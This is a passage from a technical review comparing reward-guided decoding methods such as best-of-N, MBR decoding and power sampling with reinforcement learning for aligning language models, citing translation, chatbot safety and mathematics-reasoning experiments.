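Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N approaches the optimum as outputs get longer. They assumed that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is the sum of individual token scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, with a reward that sums scores for neighbouring contexts. In their setting, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by output length, shrinks to zero.

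Real measures of utility rarely add up this way. For example, one wrong step can ruin a proof. The theorems also let N grow exponentially with response length. The bound, which does not apply to training, requires about 60,000 samples to reach a divergence of 10, or only 0.1 per token in a 100-token response.

For short outputs, the two distributions usually differ because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the optimum also depends on their size. If C had a utility of 0.51 instead of 0.8, best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time. The optimum with β at 0.2 would give C a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.51, because C would be barely better than B. Balasundaram and Rameshwar worked out when the two distributions are identical for one-step outputs. The share of outputs with a reward below r must equal exp((r − highest r) / (β(N − 1))), which rises exponentially up to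 the highest reward.

The comparison is simpler when rewards are 0 or 1. Both methods then raise the total probability of the correct answers and leave the proportions among them unchanged, so each N corresponds to some β, but which β depends on the question. With β at 0.2, the optimum raises a correct answer from a probability of 0.001 to 0.13, and best-of-N would need about 138 samples to do the same. If the correct answer starts at 0.5, the optimum raises it to 0.993, which takes best-of-N only about seven samples. A system that uses one fixed N for every question therefore does not match a model trained with one fixed β.

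### Coverage

Selection can work only if the batch contains a good output. If a good output has probability γ, then

N ≥ (1 / γ) × log(1 / ε)

samples are enough to include one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, as Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note. For a 95% chance of sampling translation C, which has a probability of 0.1, the formula gives 30 samples. For an answer such as "Joe" with a probability of 0.001, it gives about 3,000, and at one in a million, about 3 million.

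*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general measure, coverage, to compare the reference model p₀ with any better distribution π that a developer would like to match. Coverage is the average of π(y | x) / p₀(y | x) over outputs drawn from π. Low coverage is good because it means the reference model already produces π's outputs fairly often. If π always returns C, coverage is 10. For the reweighted optimum with β at 0.2, it is about 3.0. A stricter version uses the largest ratio instead of the average, and for the same optimum that ratio is 5.1. In real models, the largest ratio can be exponentially large while the average stays small.

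### Best-of-N with an imperfect scorer

Coverage also determines how much a scorer's errors matter. Let ε now be the scorer's root-mean-square error on outputs from the reference model, and C the average coverage number. Huang and colleagues proved that no decoding method can guarantee an expected reward closer to π's than a constant times √C × ε, however many samples it draws.

Best-of-N can match this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest ratio is small and the developer chooses N well. If only the average is small, the bound on its shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, so making the scorer a thousand times more accurate reduces the bound only a hundredfold. The difficulty is that a larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a good output, but also makes the scorer more likely to overrate a bad one. Huang and colleagues designed a method that controls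 these two effects with separate settings, and it achieves the best possible rate.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing the measure of success. They note that a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has a somewhat arbitrary numerical scale, and that rescaling it changes the squared error but not which output best-of-N picks. They therefore measured success by how often the returned output beats one from the reference model, and the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the method from the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote, can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

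Sriraman and Block also say that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated method in the earlier paper's experiments, giving better results or needing fewer samples. Too large an N still does harm under their measure. They propose choosing at random among the top 1/M of the samples, so developers can increase N without favouring ever more extreme scores.

Which result applies depends on the utility. For answers that are simply right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N optimal. Win rate also suits chatbots that developers evaluate through human comparisons. But it counts a slightly worse translation and a disastrous one as equal losses, so the 2025 result is more relevant where the size of an error matters.

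### Changing the penalty after training

A developer doesn't know the best β in advance, and trying several values normally means training several models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to explore other values with only one trained model.

Suppose q is the optimum for penalty strength β. The ratio q / p₀ is then proportional to exp(r / β), and raising it to a power λ gives exp(λr / β). The optimum for a penalty strength of β / λ is therefore proportional to

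p₀(y | x) × [q(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]^λ

This formula contains no reward, so the system doesn't need a scorer. The formula gives the reference model when λ is 0 and the trained model when λ is 1. Values between 0 and 1 strengthen the penalty, and values above 1 weaken it. In the running example, if the trained model is the optimum for β = 0.2, λ = 0.5 gives the row of the table for β = 0.4, and λ = 2 gives the row for β = 0.1.

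Computing this for whole outputs would again require a sum over all of them, so the method mixes the two models one token at a time. Each model produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The method samples from the probabilities that correspond to

λ × trained model's logit + (1 − λ) × reference model's logit

Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarising model with a penalty strength β of 0.1, then varied λ to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained separate models at other penalty strengths. Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and the mixed models generally performed about as well as the retrained ones. Both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong.

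Very large values of λ caused problems in other tests. On a task that required rewriting a list of arguments as natural prose without adding anything, moderate values reduced invented content, but at λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. (Alignment-Aware Decoding, the method by Berdoz and colleagues, resembles the limit of a very large λ, and it needs its rule against unlikely tokens for much the same reason.)

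Mixing doubles decoding time and memory because both models must run. Averaging the two models' weights avoids the extra time and memory but gives worse results. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using mixing to find a promising penalty strength and then retraining once at that value.

### The approximation in working token by token

A decoder that adjusts one token at a time has to score an opening before the rest of the output is generated. Suppose a model starts its answer in one of two ways with equal probability. The safe opening always leads to a reward of 0.5. The risky opening leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

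With β at 0.2, the optimum for whole outputs gives the risky opening a probability of 0.86, because exp(r / β) is so large for a reward of 1. Token-by-token Controlled Decoding would leave both openings at 0.5, because its value function predicts the average reward, which is the same for both. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, which applies the KL penalty at each token, is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. To match the whole-output optimum exactly, a decoder would replace the average reward with β × log of the average of exp(r / β), which gives a value of 0.5 for the safe opening and 0.86 for the risky one.

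Decoding-time Realignment makes a smaller error in this example. If the trained model has reached the optimum for β = 0.2 and λ is 0.5, mixing token by token gives the safe opening a probability of 0.29, while the true optimum for β = 0.4 gives it 0.35. The trained model's first-token probabilities already reflect what follows, but under a penalty of β = 0.2 rather than 0.4.

Such errors can accumulate over a long output. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) studies the related case of decoders that discard unlikely tokens and then rescale the remaining probabilities. It proves that for some models, the divergence between the distributions produced by rescaling at every token and by rescaling once for the whole output grows in proportion to the maximum length.

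The effect may be smaller in practice. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models at decoding time to predict the results of reinforcement learning, tested this on 96-token responses. Correcting for the token-by-token approximation barely changed the reward, and in all six settings it moved the distribution further from that of the model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Where the two approaches aim at different things

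Real training runs stop short of the shared optimum. PPO, the algorithm developers have most often used to train on human feedback, solves the objective only approximately. Yang et al. and Beirami et al. both cite experiments in which best-of-N achieved more reward than reinforcement learning at the same divergence, which could not happen if training had reached the optimum.

The formula also defines a separate optimum for each prompt, whereas training uses one set of weights for all prompts. An update that improves one translation can therefore improve or worsen the translation of an unrelated sentence. This lets a trained model improve even on prompts for which nobody has computed a reward. Reward-guided decoding changes only the answer to the current prompt, so it can't improve or damage the answers to others.

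Developers often train without a KL penalty on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026). Any distribution that returns only outputs with the highest reward is then optimal. Suppose a model gives one correct program a probability of 0.2 and another 0.01. With a very weak penalty, the optimum keeps the 20 to 1 ratio between them. With no penalty, a model that always writes the first program and one that always writes the second are both optimal, so the result depends on the course of training. Mittal and colleagues warn that training without a penalty can collapse onto a single response. In their experiments on a mathematics benchmark, however, weaker penalties gave higher accuracy and more stable training.

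Finally, decoding can aim at q* only if it can compute the reward. It can't compute BLEU or the usual rewards in mathematics training for a new query, because they compare the model's answer with a known one. A decoder can use a predicted reward instead, but the exponential in q* magnifies prediction errors. The network that Leblond and colleagues trained to predict BLEU had an average error of 0.112. An error of that size changes an output's weight by a factor of about 1.75 with β at 0.2, and about 9 with β at 0.05. Decoding-time Realignment replaces the reward with the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, but it needs a model already trained on that reward.

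## Which gives better outputs when both use the same utility?

Reinforcement learning and reward-guided decoding can target the same distribution, but neither reaches it exactly, so only experiments can show which gives better outputs. In a detailed comparison on translation, decoding usually raised the chosen metric more than training did, but it often lowered BLEU. In a comparison of chatbots on helpfulness and harmlessness, training did better.

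A fair test gives both approaches the same starting model and the same measure of utility, but many comparisons don't. *Quark* (2022), for example, compares several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. At decoding time, PPLM steers the text with classifiers, GeDi with models that distinguish wanted from unwanted attributes, and DExperts with two extra language models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert". Other methods change the weights. DAPT continues GPT-2's training on non-toxic web text, while PPO and the paper's own method use reinforcement learning. These methods get their information about toxicity from different sources, so a less toxic result could come from a better source rather than a better way of using it.

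*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, has a cleaner design. Its developers fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations and trained a reward model. They used the reward model for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, which returned the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 answers. Best-of-N could sample from the model before or after reinforcement learning, so the design allows a comparison of the fine-tuned model alone, with reinforcement learning, with best-of-N, and with both.

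### Training and MBR decoding with COMET

Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared these four systems in translation. They fine-tuned the pretrained model T5-Large on two large WMT datasets and two small IWSLT datasets, and trained it further with PPO, using a metric's score as the reward. For decoding, they sampled 100 translations of each sentence and chose one with MBR decoding or N-best reranking. They used BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE in turn as the utility.

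The table shows the results with COMET as the utility. Neither approach optimised BLEU or BLEURT here.

| Dataset | Metric | Neither | Training | MBR decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT16, English to German | BLEU | 35.45 | 35.90 | 33.58 | 34.92 |
| | COMET | 85.5 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| | BLEURT | 75.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| WMT15, English to French | BLEU | 35.62 | 36.62 | 34.89 | 35.97 |
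| | COMET | 80.5 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| | BLEURT | 68.1 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| IWSLT2017, English to German | BLEU | 32.75 | 34.17 | 33.33 | 33.75 |
| | COMET | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| | BLEURT | 74.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| IWSLT2017, English to French | BLEU | 41.47 | 44.48 | 39.04 | 44.24 |
| | COMET | 84.4 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| | BLEURT | 73.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 73.6 |

On every dataset, MBR decoding improved COMET at least twice as much as training did. But it lowered BLEU on three of the four datasets, while training raised BLEU on all of them. Ramos and colleagues concluded that training generalises better across metrics, and that MBR decoding may overfit to the metric it uses.

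The BLEURT scores do not fit that conclusion, because MBR decoding raised BLEURT on all four datasets and training lowered it slightly on all four. BLEURT and COMET were trained on the same human ratings, so part of MBR decoding's gain may come from errors the two metrics share. BLEU is biased too, since Freitag and colleagues' human raters preferred MBR translations that had lower BLEU scores. Ramos and colleagues used only automatic metrics, so their results cannot show which translations people would prefer.

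Their training may also have been weaker than it could have been. They trained PPO on translations generated with beam search because sampled translations scored lower, although Wu and colleagues had found that training on random samples worked better.

### BLEU and COMET-QE as the utility

When BLEU was the utility, training achieved a higher BLEU score than MBR decoding on every dataset, by only 0.02 points on WMT16 and by 0.5 to 0.6 on the other three. Training has the advantage of real references, while MBR decoding uses other candidates in their place. MBR decoding with COMET also lacks references, but a neural metric can score two translations that mean the same thing as similar even when their wording differs, so the candidates are probably better substitutes for references than they are with BLEU.

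With COMET-QE, which needs no reference, reranking the 100 candidates improved the score four to seven times as much as training did. The largest gain was on WMT15:

| English to French, WMT15 | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5 | 80.5 | 68.1 | 35.62 |
| Training | 17.7 | 82.4 | 68.1 | 36.25 |
| N-best reranking | 39.1 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 29.99 |
| Both | 36.1 | 83.4 | 67.6 | 32.61 |

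Reranking nearly tripled the COMET-QE score, but COMET was barely higher than with training, and both BLEURT and BLEU fell below the baseline. Much of the gain therefore probably came from choosing translations that COMET-QE scores too highly. The side effects were milder on the IWSLT datasets, where reranking raised BLEURT.

### Filtering the data and choosing a reward

The two WMT baselines in these comparisons had already benefited from a metric, because Ramos and colleagues had used COMET-QE to filter their training data. They kept the 500,000 highest-scoring sentence pairs of 4.5 million for German, and the top 300,000 of more than 40 million for French. They chose these sizes by fine-tuning on subsets of different sizes and comparing results on development data. For German, performance declined when they used more than 500,000 pairs.

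The next table separates the effect of filtering from that of reinforcement learning with COMET as the reward.

| Training | German, BLEU | German, COMET | French, BLEU | French, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all the data | 35.04 | 84.4 | 31.49 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered data | 35.45 | 85.5 | 35.62 | 80.5 |
| All the data, then reinforcement learning | 35.05 | 85.6 | 35.50 | 80.4 |
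| Filtered data, then reinforcement learning | 35.90 | 86.7 | 36.62 | 82.2 |

Filtering and reinforcement learning each raised COMET by about the same amount, and together they raised it by almost the sum of the two. For French, filtering alone added 4.13 points of BLEU, far more than reinforcement learning added afterwards. Selecting data by quality mattered, since fine-tuning on a random subset slightly lowered BLEU in both languages. Filtering instead by the similarity of each sentence pair in the multilingual model XLM-R lowered French BLEU to 25.04.

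Ramos and colleagues also argue that COMET is a better reward than BLEU, even for improving BLEU. On the filtered WMT data, training on COMET gave BLEU scores of 35.90 for German and 36.62 for French, compared with 35.55 and 36.26 for training on BLEU. On the IWSLT datasets, however, training on BLEU gave BLEU scores that were 0.31 and 0.10 points higher. The COMET scores of the resulting models never differed by more than 0.1.

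Two rewards this different would normally produce models that differ more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from something both training runs shared, such as the sharpening that Choshen and colleagues observed with a constant reward. A run with a constant reward would have tested this. COMET-QE worked about as well as the other two rewards, so developers can train on sentences that nobody has translated.

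### Helpfulness and harmlessness

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* compares training and decoding for chatbots that should be both helpful and harmless. One model, r, scores helpfulness, and another, c, scores harm. Best-of-20 returns the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

The weight λ determines how much harm counts against a response. The paper's method sets a limit on average harm and searches for the smallest λ that meets it, using 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, this gave a λ of about 0.6.

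The training methods were Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness under a limit on average harm, and SafeDPO, which learns directly from preference data. All methods started from the same fine-tuned model. A separate pair of 7-billion-parameter scorers and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the responses to 1,024 test prompts.

Safe RLHF achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both the separate scorers and GPT-4o-mini. Best-of-20 came first among the decoding methods. The separate scorers rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal. Token-by-token methods, including ARGS and Controlled Decoding, made responses less harmful than the starting model's but, according to the separate scorers, also less helpful.

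Across all the systems, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scorers. GPT-4o-mini seems to have largely judged overall quality rather than each quality separately, and its ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with λ.

With λ at zero, best-of-20 had an average harm score of −3.50 (lower is less harmful). Raising λ to about 0.6 lowered the score to −4.13, and raising it to about 17 lowered the score to −4.52. No value of λ could lower it to −5, because best-of-20 cannot return anything safer than the safest of its 20 samples. More samples might therefore narrow Safe RLHF's lead.

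### When training reduces the benefit of decoding

Developers can also combine the two approaches, but the gains are not additive. When Ramos and colleagues applied MBR decoding with COMET to a model already trained on COMET, BLEU was higher on all four datasets than with MBR decoding alone. COMET rose slightly on one dataset and fell on the other three. Training may have made the 100 candidates more alike, which would give MBR decoding less variety to choose from.

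Using different metrics for training and decoding gave better results on the WMT datasets. Training on COMET-QE and then using MBR decoding with COMET gave the highest BLEURT scores of any system tested, 77.2 for German and 70.0 for French. On the IWSLT datasets, a system without reinforcement learning did better, using COMET-QE to rerank the candidates and then MBR decoding with COMET.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured the loss of variety directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, on 2,490 competition problems and tested it on 276 others. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. Their measure was max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. This is the utility of best-of-N with N = k and a perfect scorer.

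| Training | One sample | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.397 | 0.688 |
| GRPO, three updates per batch | 0.401 | 0.701 |
| Training for max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 |

GRPO improved single samples but slightly worsened the best of 128 samples. It concentrated the model's probability on fewer programs, so some correct programs that the original model wrote occasionally became almost impossible to sample.

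Decoding also needed very few samples to match training. The best of two samples from the original model scored 0.411, more than a single sample after either version of GRPO in the table. Four passes through the training data raised the single-sample score to 0.428, but the best of four samples from the original model scored 0.485. This comparison gives decoding an advantage, because it selects programs with the same tests that determine their final score, and someone who asks for a program may not have any tests.

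### Training for a particular decoder

If a system will use best-of-N, the model that gives the best single output may be the wrong one to train. Suppose one model always returns translation B, which has a utility of 0.5. Another returns A 70% of the time and C 30%, for an expected utility of 0.38. With best-of-4 and a perfect scorer, the first model still gets 0.5, while the second gets about 0.66.

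Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, take the decoder into account during training. Their goal is a high win rate when both the trained model and the reference model use the same decoder. They prove that for any decoder, ordinary training with a KL penalty can reach the best solution if it uses a suitably transformed reward. Their practical method has three steps:

1. **Calibration.** For each training prompt, sample 100 responses from the reference model. Replace the reward of any new response with u, the share of those 100 that it beats.
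2. **Transformation.** Change u to suit the decoder. For best-of-4, the new reward is e^(10u).
3. **Training.** Use PPO to maximise the new reward with the usual KL penalty.

The transformation makes excellent responses count far more than average ones. A response that beats half of the samples scores about 148, one that beats 90% scores about 8,100, and one that beats them all scores about 22,000. The difference between bad and average responses becomes negligible, since best-of-4 would probably discard both.

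Calibration also makes it possible to compare transformations before training because, without ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any reference model and reward. With a transformation Φ and penalty strength β, the reweighted optimum has a density over u proportional to exp(Φ(u) / β). If F(u) is the share of the trained model's responses that fall below u, the win rate with best-of-N is

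1 − ∫₀¹ F(u)ᴺ × N × u^(N − 1) du

An unchanged model has F(u) = u, which gives a win rate of one half. Balashankar and colleagues used this formula to find that e^(10u) is almost as good as the best possible transformation for best-of-4, and that rewards designed for single samples are worse.

In tests on Google's PaLM 2 with best-of-4 decoding, the method achieved win rates up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarising than the best competing training method, which also used best-of-4. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The method did not depend on knowing the exact number of samples, since the transformations suited to best-of-2 and best-of-4 also beat the competing methods with 32 samples.

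The same approach can protect against an attacker who samples many responses and uses the most harmful one. The suitable reward for this case is −e^(−10u), which heavily penalises the worst responses and hardly distinguishes between good ones. Using this reward raised the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5% when both models returned the worst of their samples.

The max@k training in Bagirov and colleagues' experiment achieves a similar effect by changing how GRPO assigns credit. It considers every possible group of k outputs from a batch of n. Each output is credited with the highest reward in every group that contains it, and the method divides the total by the number of possible groups. Suppose a batch contains A, B and C once each, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and k is 2. The best rewards are 0.5 for the pair A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. The new rewards are

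- A: (0.5 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.43
- B: (0.5 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.43
- C: (0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

A and B now receive the same credit, so training no longer favours B over A. It favours only C, which a perfect scorer would pick over any other output.

This calculation assumes that the samples come from the current model, but GRPO often uses one batch for several updates, and the model has changed by the second. Bagirov and colleagues therefore added a correction based on how much each output's probability has changed. The correction seems to matter, because four versions of best-of-N training without it scored between 0.647 and 0.702 on the best of 128, all below the untrained model's 0.710. Their method scored 0.718, only slightly better than the untrained model, but on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, it raised the score from 0.619 to 0.710.

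*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems that will use different scorers for different users. In its example, each output is a number y between 0 and 1. One user wants a number near 0 and has a utility of 1 − y², while another wants a number near 1 and has a utility of 1 − (1 − y)². A model trained on the average of the two utilities always returns 0.5, which gives each user 0.75. If each user will instead get the better of two samples, the best model spreads its outputs evenly from 0 to 1. Each user's expected utility is then about 0.83, compared with 0.67 from a single sample of the same model.

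Language models behaved similarly when Takakura and colleagues rewarded responses for being close to either 50 or 150 tokens long. Ordinary GRPO on the average reward produced medium-length responses, while their method produced a mixture of short and long ones. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, with larger reward models as judges. With a single sample, their method was no better than ordinary training on a weighted sum of the two rewards, but with best-of-4 it gave a better trade-off between them.

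## Can better sampling replace reinforcement learning for reasoning?

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Some researchers argue that it mainly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to give correct answers it already gave occasionally. If so, a good enough sampler should get the same answers from the original model without further training or a reward. Experiments on easier mathematics largely support this idea, but most experiments on harder problems do not.

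### What the original model can already solve

The main evidence for sharpening comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

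A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and zero. Average accuracy with one answer rises from 6% to 40%. But with 128 answers per problem, the base model's pass@k is about 96%, and the trained model's is only 50%. (Bagirov and colleagues' programming model, whose best of 128 samples got slightly worse after GRPO, shows a mild form of the same effect.)

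When k is large, a model can also solve problems by lucky guessing. Answers in AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they checked only about half a dozen problems per model, and most of those also had a sound solution.

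They concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions within its existing range but does not extend that range. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions often extended it.

### A sharper distribution

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to write down a sharper distribution and sample from it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescale:

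p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α

They use α = 4, which turns a 2 to 1 probability ratio between two answers into 16 to 1. The formula contains no measure of utility. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the resulting distribution is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is β(α − 1) × log p(y | x), a multiple of the model's own log-likelihood.

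This helps only if more probable answers tend to be better. In the running example, α = 4 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001, and the expected utility falls from 0.35 to 0.22. Mathematics is more promising because it was the only area where Zenn and Geiping found that, on average, more probable answers to the same question were more often correct.

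Lowering the temperature to 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution because it raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every step. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. With α = 4, the power distribution raises the first solution's probability to 0.61. Low-temperature sampling compares only the openings, which have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and so lowers the first solution's probability to 0.16, even though it was the most likely solution before sharpening.

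### How power sampling works

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two versions of a text at a time:

1. Generate the next block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the answer so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Switch to the new version with probability min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new)), where q is the probability that the low-temperature sampler generates that version's regenerated part. Otherwise keep the old version.
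4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The factor with q corrects for the sampler proposing some versions more often than others. Suppose that, in the running example, the algorithm proposes whole translations by sampling them from the unmodified model. For a switch from B to A, the formula gives 2⁴ × 1/2 = 8, so the algorithm always makes the switch. For a switch from A to B, it gives 1/8. With enough repetitions, the resulting text follows the power distribution. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, ten repetitions per block generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

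### Results against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one final answer per question. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
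| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On the Qwen model, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. But a lower temperature alone accounts for 13.0 of the 20.8 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The Phi results are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than they look, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

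Power sampling also kept more variety in its outputs than GRPO did. On MATH500 with a related Qwen model, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

### Faster samplers

The original algorithm is slow partly because it has to finish each comparison before starting the next. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured it at 28 times the duration of ordinary sampling on Qwen2.5-7B. Their own method develops many partial answers in parallel at a temperature of 1/α. At each token, it multiplies the weight of each partial answer by

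Σ_v p(v | text so far)^α

which is large when the model is confident about the next token. When a few partial answers hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops the rest. It took only 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 71.5% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the original algorithm.

Other researchers kept the step-by-step comparisons but changed where the algorithm restarts generation. Most tokens in a proof only carry out an earlier decision, such as whether to use induction or contradiction, so a random restart usually changes only details. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, restart mostly at points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised MATH500 accuracy from 67.4% with random restarts to 71.9%. The method in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues,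 2026) skips blocks where the model is never very uncertain, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original algorithm.

Training can also build the gain from better sampling into a model's weights, much as BOND does for best-of-N. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling with 16 candidates added 12.4 points to an untrained model's accuracy, while a model trained to imitate the power distribution gained 11.6 points with a single output.

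### Are the samplers reaching their target?

Talwar and colleagues argue that the power distribution itself explains little of the gains. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 parallel answers, the effective number of answers fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each restart, and the final 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings. Changing α barely affected how likely the outputs were. A simpler method that periodically kept the most likely partial answers and copied them largely reproduced the gains.

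They then trained a model directly towards the power distribution. It came much closer to the target than the samplers did, but it was more accurate than low-temperature sampling only in some cases, where the base model was already fairly good at the task. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain in *Sharpen Without Search* and suggests that the benefit of this training depends heavily on the model and the task.

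Selecting among finished answers does not seem to be enough. Zhou and colleagues gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their own sampler and returned the answer with the highest average log-likelihood. Their sampler beat plain best-of-N in all six comparisons and low-temperature best-of-N in five of six. The method that Talwar and colleagues found so effective selects among answers before they are finished.

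Optimizing too strongly for likelihood can make a model less accurate. Mittal and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the base model's log-likelihood as the reward. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH-500 rose from 58.3% to a peak of 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% as training continued. The model had learned to write shorter and shorter answers because of the same length bias that Stahlberg and Byrne found in translation. When Mittal and colleagues computed likelihood over a fixed length instead, the model finished at 60.0%. They think sampling for likely answers helps mainly because a sampler with a limited budget cannot fully reach its target.

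### Harder problems

Mittal and colleagues also compared power sampling with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. They used the 3-billion-parameter model on the two easier benchmarks and a stronger 4-billion-parameter model on two math competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Benchmark | Plain sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
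| Minerva | 23.0 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

On the harder sets, power sampling did worse than plain sampling, but sharpening may not be the cause. With α = 1, power sampling should be identical to plain sampling, yet it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024 instead of 29.5%. Some other feature of the sampler evidently lowered accuracy, and raising α from 1 to 4 recovered most of the loss. Reinforcement learning still did far better. It also raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 45.6% to 66.7%, although 16 answers are probably too few to show the crossover that Yue and colleagues found.

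Zhou and colleagues report better results for sampling on hard problems. On AIME 2026, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 13.1% with their method, compared with 4.8% with plain sampling and 6.4% with sampling at a low temperature. They left greedy decoding out of that comparison, and another experiment shows why that matters.

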